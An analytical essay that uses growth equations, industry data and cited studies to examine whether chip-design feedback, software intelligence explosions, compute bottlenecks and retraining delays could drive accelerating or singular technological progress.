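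A few months later, *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reported that 80% of Intel's servers worked on chip design, 64,000 machines in all. Each design needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Adjusting the mask patterns so that light would print the intended shapes took another 16,000 to 23,000 jobs for each complex layer. For simulations, one of the newest servers could replace up to 13 older ones with single-core processors. Going back to computers from 1998 would have meant buying a great many of them, so Yudkowsky's guess of one month looks too low. But the figures don't show how much longer a chip would have taken.

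The chip industry's joint roadmap, the ITRS, tried to estimate how much money better design tools had saved. Its *Design* (2001) put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld device at about $15 million, compared with $342 million if tools had not improved since 1993. A later edition put the cost for a portable device's chip in 2011 at $40 million, compared with $7.7 billion without the advances made from 1993 to 2009, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*. The tools had thus cut the cost about 190-fold in sixteen years, while the number of transistors grew 256-fold under Moore's law. Taken at face value, these figures put a at about 0.95 for design work.

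That value would favour Hanson, but it is too high for chip research as a whole. The savings came from better software and methods as well as faster computers. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports that the roadmap's cost figures were based on information from one company about one design. Above all, the figures leave out the research into manufacturing processes that makes transistors smaller. ITRS notes that the industry invested far more in process research than in design tools, and that the number of available transistors was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them.

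In its annual report on its computing, Intel (2025) lists a 19-week reduction in the part of the design cycle before first silicon. If a leading-edge design takes 18 to 36 months, this is between an eighth and a quarter of the total. The gain is real, but a one-off saving of this size is little help in estimating *a* until someone also reports how much more computing power it took.

### What a resistive term does

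In the same set of comments as Hanson's, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford dismissed singularities in general. He wrote that a "simple resistive term", a part of an equation that subtracts from growth, could remove any of them, and that such terms always exist. He had in mind glitches, power failures and interference from hostile people.

Whether it removes the singularity depends on how it grows. Take the case λ − β = 0.2 from the first table, where x becomes infinite after 14 years. Suppose breakdowns destroy a fixed percentage of x each year, and that this loss cancels half the growth at the start:

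dx/dt = 0.347·(x^1.2 − 0.5·x).

The singularity still occurs, after 20 years instead of 14, because the loss grows more slowly than the gain. Benford's claim is therefore false for some resistive terms. To stop the singularity, the loss has to catch up with the gain as x rises. A loss proportional to x² does:

dx/dt = 0.347·(x^1.2 − ε·x²).

Growth now stops at the level where the two terms are equal. The constant ε is the share of growth lost at the start.

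| ε | x levels off at | Half that level reached after | Moore's law would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 316 | 10.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 13 years | 31 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 14 years | 64 years |

Each of the three terms removes the singularity. With the first, the technology gets only a few years ahead of Moore's law. With the third, 64 years of progress happen in 14 years, most of it in the final months. Nobody could have detected the resistance at the start. Ord makes the same point about an effect like overcrowding, which starts very small and eventually dominates.

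The physical limits on chips' energy efficiency act like a resistive term and leave room for about eight doublings, which is much closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

### The work that computers don't speed up

Faster computers also help research less and less if they speed up only part of it. Suppose 80% of a research project's time goes to work that speeds up in proportion to computing power, and the rest goes to work that doesn't, such as waiting for experiments. If computers become ten times as fast, the project takes 28% of its original time, and the unaffected work makes up 71% of that. Even with infinitely fast computers, the project would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

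In the equation, a is the share of the project's time that faster computers can shorten. It starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.29 after the tenfold improvement. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, g peaks at 2.3 times its starting value, when computers are 16 times as fast, and then declines. The net exponent starts at 0.6, which would produce a singularity if it stayed constant, but it falls as a falls. Any task that takes a fixed amount of time eventually has this effect, however small its share at the start.

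The same thing happens inside the computers used to design chips. Intel (2024) timed its design software on two servers with processors of the same generation, one with 32 cores and one with 64 cores running at a lower clock speed. Simulating a set of circuits took 59 minutes with 32 cores and 33 minutes with 64. Checking that signals would arrive on time took 160 minutes with 32 cores and 153 minutes with 64, because that program could use at most 32 cores at once. Intel's design jobs rarely benefit from more than 32 cores.

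In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. With a thousandfold improvement over twenty years, computers could do much the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing would then become a negligible part of the economy, and growth would depend on everything else. Or digital technology could take over more and more of production, and those parts of the economy would improve at the pace of computers. Communications had already made this change around 1990, when its productivity growth jumped from the 4% or 5% a year of previous decades to about 70% a year.

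Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the amount of computing people buy when its price falls by 1%. If the price falls by a factor of a thousand and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 32 times as much computing and their spending on it falls by 97%. With an elasticity of 1.2, they buy about 4,000 times as much and spend four times as much. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share stable and lets growth continue at its familiar rate of about 3%, which is the knife-edge in Quiggin's title. He thought the true value was a little above 1, and suggested it might stay near 1 because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step in quality requires multiplying the computing power.

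An elasticity above 1 would by itself only raise the economy's growth rate towards that of computers. For a singularity, the extra growth would also have to make computers improve faster.

Quiggin's test applies to chip research too. If computing takes a shrinking share of research spending as it gets cheaper, the people and laboratories become the bottleneck and a falls. If its share grows, a can rise. Intel had 64,000 design machines in 2009, which implies about 80,000 servers in all. By 2024 it had more than 390,000 servers, each much faster. That suggests an elasticity above 1, although harder designs would have increased Intel's demand for computing even at a constant price.

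## Could software improvement escape the limits of hardware?

A company that develops AI can get more from the chips it already has by improving the programs they run. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, or a more capable one. If those researchers then find still better algorithms, each improvement can lead to the next without new hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips.

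Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that this loop could also run much faster than the one in chipmaking. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include Eth, Davidson, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

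By one estimate, today's chips could support a workforce of millions of AI researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI's chips could run 20 million researchers. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research.

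Hiring millions of researchers overnight would suddenly speed up progress, but progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if each improvement added enough researchers to make up for the easy improvements it used up.

### Returns to software research

Let x be software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computation achieves. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers grows in proportion to x, and progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as in chipmaking. Papers on AI usually report the ratio λ/β. Many call it r, but here r remains the exponent in dx/dt = k·x^r, which in this case equals 1 + λ − β. Both the ratio and the exponent exceed 1 when λ exceeds β. The ratio is easier to picture. If it is 1, doubling the research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, and if it is 2, efficiency quadruples.

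Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications, as earlier work had done. They measured results using existing estimates of how fast algorithms in each field had become more efficient. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields start at about 0.4 and 0.7, so the data there are also compatible with progress that slows down.

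Chan and colleagues averaged these results to see how quickly progress could accelerate. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. After about 17 months, software would be roughly 370 times as efficient and improving ten times as fast as today. If the equation still held, x would become infinite two months later.

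The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers gets 2.6 times as much done, whereas duplicated work usually keeps λ below 1. When growth is steady, the ratio λ/β can be estimated much better than either number alone. If λ is 1 and the estimated ratio is right, β is 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If the estimate of β is right instead, progress doesn't accelerate at all.

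Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because ideas spread between fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections inspired by work on computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, its rough share of research spending, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. They took language-model software to be improving at about 1.1 a year, so the ratio of software improvement to growth in effort is 0.96.

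That ratio is just below the threshold of 1, but it depends heavily on the figure of 1.1. If software doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it improves at a rate of 1.85 a year. Dividing this by the same figure for research effort gives a ratio of 1.6. Nobody can tell from these data alone whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Some of the errors bias the ratio in a known direction. OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including academics would raise the ratio. But computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from bigger computers, or may appear only on them. Chan and colleagues warn that the ratio would then be lower on fixed hardware. They also note that the estimates track the computing needed to train a model, whereas the size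 of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run one.

The equation may fail at this scale. Economists built it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill observe that it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many star researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a variant in which the current level of software limits what extra research can achieve. His version avoids the absurd result but is harder to fit to data.

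The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Any number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would discover very little. A few AI systems far better at research than any person might discover a great deal, but we can't tell how much from the ratio or the paper counts.

### When experiments need more chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips, and copying AI researchers doesn't add chips.

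Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and ten servers. If every test needs one of each, the laboratory can run ten tests at a time, and ten extra researchers would have nothing to do. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If a researcher could instead work out by thought whatever a test on a server would show, researchers and servers would be perfect substitutes, and ten extra researchers would raise output by half.

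The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. The table shows how much research output grows when a laboratory adds labour but no computing power, assuming both are equally important at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
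| Infinite | 5.5 times the output | 500 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Whenever σ is below 1, the chips limit how much extra labour can speed up progress. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the third row to present the objection that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit would rule out a singularity on fixed hardware, although a year's progress would take 12 days. The second and third rows also show why σ is hard to measure. They differ by about an eighth with ten times the labour, and they separate clearly only with far more labour than any laboratory has had.

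In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for AI companies. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, computing power and labour were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In the other model, which allows for experiments that have to grow as the largest AI models grow, the two inputs were strong complements, with σ close to zero. Whitfill and Wu caution that their figures for research computing and wages are patchy. Better figures alone wouldn't settle which model is right, because the two differ in what they assume a useful experiment is.

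Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which σ equals 1. Computing power has a weight of two-thirds, as in their second measure of research effort, so ten times as many researchers using the same chips do only 2.2 times as much research. This divides λ/β by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of efficiency would then take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. The two-thirds weight is a guess based on how companies divide their budgets, but the result would reverse only if that guess were far too high. For the average ratio of 1.39, the true weight would have to be below 28%.

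One reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If an improvement doubles both, research output doubles regardless of σ, and the original condition, λ above β, applies again. Some people doubt that the number of experiments would grow as quickly as the number of researchers, but any improvement that increases both weakens the objection.

This reply fails if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as many operations as the training run it is meant to improve. A better algorithm lets the company train a better model with the same number of operations, but a test still needs a hundredth of that number, so the chips can run no more tests than before. For this reason, Chan and colleagues say that greater efficiency doesn't by itself remove the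 bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. The Transformer's advantage, for example, is large in big training runs but relatively small in little ones, so a laboratory limited to small tests might have overlooked it.

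However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do this and favour ideas that need fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The Transformer is a strong example for the pessimistic view, but it was developed when computing power was growing rapidly and companies had less reason to look for improvements that small experiments could find.

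### Tasks that only people can do

Until AI can do every research task, people can be a bottleneck too. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a research field using the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology helps. Greater efficiency gives AI more research output per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one doesn't fully make up for doing less of another.

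Suppose people have to do 10% of the tasks in research, and AI does the rest instantly and free of charge. If the tasks are perfect complements, Amdahl's law applies and research goes ten times as fast as it did with people alone. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, it goes 100 times as fast. Cheaper AI can't raise either figure. If AI becomes capable enough to cut the human share to 5%, the figures rise to 20 and 400. So for research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over tasks until none are left.

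### Adding chips and money to the loop

Hardware doesn't have to stay fixed during a software explosion, because AI can also help design chips and earn income that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model of several research sectors. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and an economic one, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

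Feedback loops that are each too weak to make gains grow can be strong enough together. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% gain in software leads, through software research, to a further gain of 0.8%. That leads to another 0.64%, and the gains keep shrinking, adding up to 5% including the first 1%. Now suppose that 1% better software also makes chips 0.3% better, and that 1% better chips improve software by 0.8% because they run more AI researchers. The route through chips adds 0.24%, so each 1% gain in software now leads to a further 1.04%, and the gains grow from round to round. Money from higher output would increase them further.

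Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in the other sectors, and the simulation reached a literal singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or how much those tasks would slow research down.

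Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, even if automating 5% of research outside software seems modest. Six years covers only about two generations of TSMC's manufacturing processes, so hardware could contribute much in that time only if most of its gains came from better designs or from building more chips, rather than from smaller transistors.

### What the laboratories have measured

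AI companies publish more about how much work AI does than about how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues collect Anthropic's figures for code and supervised work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how much code Anthropic produces per person. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on AI.

| Measure | Change | Period |
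|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | from a few percent to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | from 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Code output per person at Anthropic | eightfold rise | from the release of Claude Code, its programming tool, to 2026 |
| Daily AI spending of the median OpenAI researcher | from almost nothing to about $600 | February to August 2026 |

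None of these figures measures research speed. If writing code had taken a third of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same project would take 71% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The 26% figure implies a similar gain: people can now do about 1.35 times as much, if they would otherwise have done all of that work themselves and AI's version needs no checking. The gain is smaller if AI mostly does jobs that nobody would have bothered with.

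OpenAI's figure measures use through spending, which levelled off at around $150 a day in early July and then quadrupled by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably found the model useful, but daily spending of $600 doesn't show how many days of work it saved. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

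Controlled experiments could measure the effect directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations outside the leading companies can afford such tests at the largest scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.

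### A faster pace or a rising one

Even a reliable speed-up figure wouldn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's output and then stop getting better, while companies keep expanding their research at the old pace. Software improves faster for a while, but the problems get harder sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. With a ratio λ/β of 1.39, software ends up 2.6 times as efficient as it would have been, a lead of about six months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months.

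Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger case, in which AI can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They argue that full automation is not sufficient for this. If λ is below β, progress at a fully automated laboratory could start extremely fast and still slow down with every improvement.

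*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example if a company spends far more on chips.

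To estimate it, researchers would have to know how much more each new model speeds up research than the one before. Two of the economists behind the self-sustaining acceleration paper work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of model capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. The note lists several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data, chips or experiments. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

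### The best possible program

Software on fixed hardware can't keep improving forever. A given set of chips has finite memory, so it can hold only finitely many programs. On any test with a fixed time limit, one of those programs scores at least as well as all the others, and research can't find a better one.

For some simple tasks, mathematicians know exactly how efficient a program can be. Finding the largest of a million unsorted numbers takes at least 999,999 comparisons, because every other number must turn out smaller in at least one comparison. No designer, however intelligent, could write a program that always succeeds with fewer. Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed for AI research. The price of getting a language model to reach a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to estimates that Chan and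 colleagues cite. Part of that came from cheaper hardware, but falls this large suggest that the early programs used far more computation than they needed.

How far progress could accelerate depends on how much more efficient software can become. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast only once software is about 370 times as efficient. If the best possible program were 100 times as efficient as today's, the growth rate could rise at most sixfold before improvement ended. If it were a million times as efficient, the rate could in principle rise about 200-fold.

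Data also limit software improvement, since even a perfect learning algorithm can't extract information that its data don't contain. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. AI research allows something similar, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, getting a result often requires waiting for a laboratory experiment, so software that very quickly gets better at improving itself may still learn slowly about the rest of the world.

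## What if each round of improvement takes a minimum time?

Every feedback loop involves some delay. Engineers have to design, make and test a better chip before they can use it to design the next one, and an AI company has to finish training a model before the model can do any research. Equations such as dx/dt = k·x^r leave out these delays, so in them every gain speeds up progress immediately.

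A smooth curve can often describe growth well enough even when each round takes a minimum time. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In chipmaking and AI, the steps last months or years, and Ord found that taking them into account changes the conditions under which a singularity is possible.

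### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose improvement comes in rounds, and each round adds x², where x is the level at the start of the round. If x begins at 1, the level after each of the first five rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten rounds it has 209 digits. Under the continuous equation dx/dt = x², x becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, x has only reached 2 by then.

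Rounds of fixed length can't produce a singularity, however much each round adds, because only finitely many of them end before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

The table applies this to a technology that starts at the Moore's law rate and has a net exponent (λ − β) of 0.2. Throughout each round, engineers use the tools they had at its start.

| Gain after | 6 years | 12 years | 15 years | 18 years |
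|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 15-fold | 7,400-fold | infinite since year 14 | – |
| One-year rounds | 13-fold | 2,000-fold | 2.5 million-fold | over 1,500 digits |
| Three-year rounds | 10-fold | 530-fold | 20,000-fold | 39 million-fold |
| Moore's law | 8-fold | 64-fold | 181-fold | 512-fold |

The delay makes little difference at first, when x changes only modestly within a round. It matters most near the predicted singularity, where x in the smooth equation doubles an enormous number of times in less than one round.

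The conclusion still holds when rounds overlap, as they do in real research, where companies work on several generations at once. If x grows continuously at a rate set by its level a fixed time T earlier, then during the first period of length T the rate depends only on levels x reached before the period began, so x stays finite. The same argument applies to every later period.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a related limit for a fixed reproduction number R above 1. If an improvement takes time τ to feed back into better research, a small lead can grow at a rate of at most log(R)/τ, however much research effort a company adds. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the lead can double at most once every six months.

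### When rounds get shorter

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, after the term for the spread of diseases and nuclear chain reactions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. His theorem is that x has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
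- the gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so x is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, x can never exceed its starting value plus that total. A singularity therefore requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite one. When both conditions hold, every round ends before t*, the sum of the generation times. Because the total gain has no finite limit, x passes every finite level before t*.

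A singularity requires all the rounds together to take a finite time, and generation times can approach zero without meeting that condition. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds last 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/2^n years, all the rounds together take one year, and x has a singularity at the end of that year as long as the gains add up to infinity.

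An excess in one condition can't make up for a shortfall in the other, so a loop that never reaches a singularity can grow much faster for decades than one that does. Ord describes a loop in which the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies x by 2^x. If x starts at 1, it has 620 digits after 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In another of his loops, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to x. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, although x has risen by only about 415 after 99 years.

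The condition on generation times has the same borderline as the continuous blow-up condition. When machines speed up their own development, an nth generation n times as fast as the first does not meet the condition, but one n² times as fast meets it easily.

It also shows how fast physical processes would have to run for a literal singularity. In the series that takes one year in total, the twentieth round lasts 30 seconds. The forty-fifth lasts about 0.9 microseconds, in which light travels about 270 metres. People or machines would have to invent, build and test an improvement in that time, and the next one in half that time.

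### Why the doubling time can mislead

A shrinking doubling time looks like evidence that the rounds are getting shorter, but it may only mean that each round achieves more. The average doubling time during a round is

doubling time = T / log₂(gain factor),

where the gain factor is the number by which the round multiplies x.

In a loop whose rounds always last a year, the first round might multiply x by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time would fall from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half, and would be about 17 hours in the tenth year. But x would still be finite at every date, because each round takes a year.

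In Felten's series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Here the doubling time halves only once a year, so each year contains twice as many doublings as the last. Each round adds another year, so the total time grows without limit.

Fitting a smooth power law to the yearly gains would give a returns exponent close to 2. After the third round, the fitted equation would predict a singularity in less than two days, even though the fourth round would still take a year.

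### How long real rounds take

In chipmaking, the longest waits are for factories. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

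The wafer figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, as reprinted by EMSNow. The estimate for training a large AI model comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the rough figures for the longest and shortest loops come from Ord. The shortest loop is revising a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and lets it use tools. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody has measured how much time faster thinking would save in each case.

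| Round | Time | Faster thinking could shorten | Still has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a scaffold | seconds | nearly all of it | tests of the new version |
| Training a large model | about 3 months | the preparation | the computation itself |
| Processing an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | some of the queuing | up to 1,400 process steps |
| Designing a leading-edge chip | 18–36 months | most of the design work | simulations and test chips |
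| Building a factory and reaching full output | 3–5 years | planning and fault-finding | construction, machinery, trial wafers |
| Developing a process and ramping it up | 5–7 years | the choice of experiments | experiments and a factory |
| Replacing EUV lithography | decades | theory and design | prototypes and new suppliers |

According to EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of their time in the factory queuing for machines, so the wafer figure is not a physical minimum. A manufacturer could finish each wafer much sooner by processing fewer of them, but its output would fall. Better scheduling might save some time without reducing output.

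Wafers have also been taking longer to make. EmbeddedRelated quotes an estimate of 1 to 1.5 days for each patterned layer, or 0.8 days in the best factories. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers, and a 7 nm chip was expected to have 80 to 85. EUV machines save some layers because they print fine patterns in fewer exposures. Even so, SemiAnalysis reported that a wafer took about three months in TSMC's 5 nm process and much longer in its 3 nm process. Design also has to start earlier. SemiWiki quotes TSMC as saying that it now begins working with customers at least two to three years ahead because its processes have become more complex.

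The time it takes to make a wafer also slows down research. If testing a new process requires a complete wafer, engineers can run only about 13 to 18 tests one after another in five years, even if they always know immediately what to try next. They can run many tests in parallel and try out single steps more quickly, and better simulations could replace some tests. These methods make each round more productive, but the last few tests on real wafers still take months.

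AI training is easier to shorten because its length is partly a choice, though companies have so far chosen longer runs. The research group Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further stops being worthwhile.

That limit reflects a trade-off. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start training early, or wait for better algorithms and chips and train for less time. If those improve at a combined continuous rate g, the best training run lasts 1/g, so faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3-fold a year and in chips' performance per dollar at 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the best run 8.6 months. If the continuous rate for algorithms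 rose tenfold, the best run would last about a month.

The final training run is only part of a round. As Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. They also have to check the result. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the things that could limit growth, and notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

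### Does retraining stop software progress from accelerating?

Many improvements to AI software help only after a company trains a new model from scratch. If that always took three months, there could be at most four rounds of improvement a year. Tom Davidson examined this objection in his 2025 note for Forethought and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

His main argument treats a round as two steps, research and then training. Suppose that if training took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of research doubled. This is his rough estimate, and he thinks the true number could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve the training time. It can do this with one more doubling of efficiency, which it uses to train an equally good model in half the time instead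 of a better model in the same time. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, and the returns exponent r falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1.

Retraining slows acceleration more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research without retraining, it would take two with retraining. The argument assumes that the steps never overlap, which overstates the delay, since researchers can keep working while a model trains. But it also assumes that companies can finish training sooner by dividing it among enough chips. If they can't, Davidson says, retraining could slow progress much more.

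He also built a simple simulation that starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to continuously updating the model. The table gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
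|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, but only 20% longer in the first argument. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs, which companies shorten gradually in the first argument as progress speeds up. In the simulation, full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 30 or 100 days. Some of the difference must also come from giving half the chips to training. Davidson thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or companies find large gains that need no retraining, such as better prompts and more efficient ways to run a finished model.

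The infinities in his simulation don't contradict Ord's theorem, because the simulation sets no minimum time for an update. With a minimum, progress could still accelerate for a while, but it couldn't become infinite. The available improvements also limit how short training can get. If companies use one in every six doublings of software efficiency to shorten training, and software can become only a million times as efficient, they can cut a 100-day run to about ten days. Cutting it to a minute would take about 103 doublings in all, an efficiency gain of more than 10^30.

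### What happens at the minimum

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already extremely short, but they improve only a small part of the system. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may make some gains in the first few minutes, but it will probably run out of useful changes without a better model inside the scaffold. A singularity would need a loop that is very short and can keep finding improvements by itself.

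If each round has a minimum length, the path Ord considers plausible has four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the fractional rate of improvement rises. Once rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, AI approaches the limit of what is possible and levels off.

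For example, suppose every round doubles x, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the last. Without a minimum, the rounds add up to ten years and end in a singularity. If no round can take less than a month, x still grows the same way for the first 24 rounds, which take a little over nine years, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching x during that time. After that, x doubles every month, and at the ten-year mark it is about nine billion times its starting value.

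The third phase appears only if the technology can improve enough. In this example, x has grown 17 million-fold by the time rounds reach their minimum. If the technology could improve only a million-fold, it would level off while the rounds were still getting shorter.

Ord's path also assumes that each round multiplies x by about the same factor. Better tools raise that factor, while harder problems lower it. If the tools have the larger effect, the factor keeps growing even at the minimum generation time, and growth stays super-exponential without becoming singular. If the problems have the larger effect, the factor shrinks and growth in the third phase is slower than exponential.

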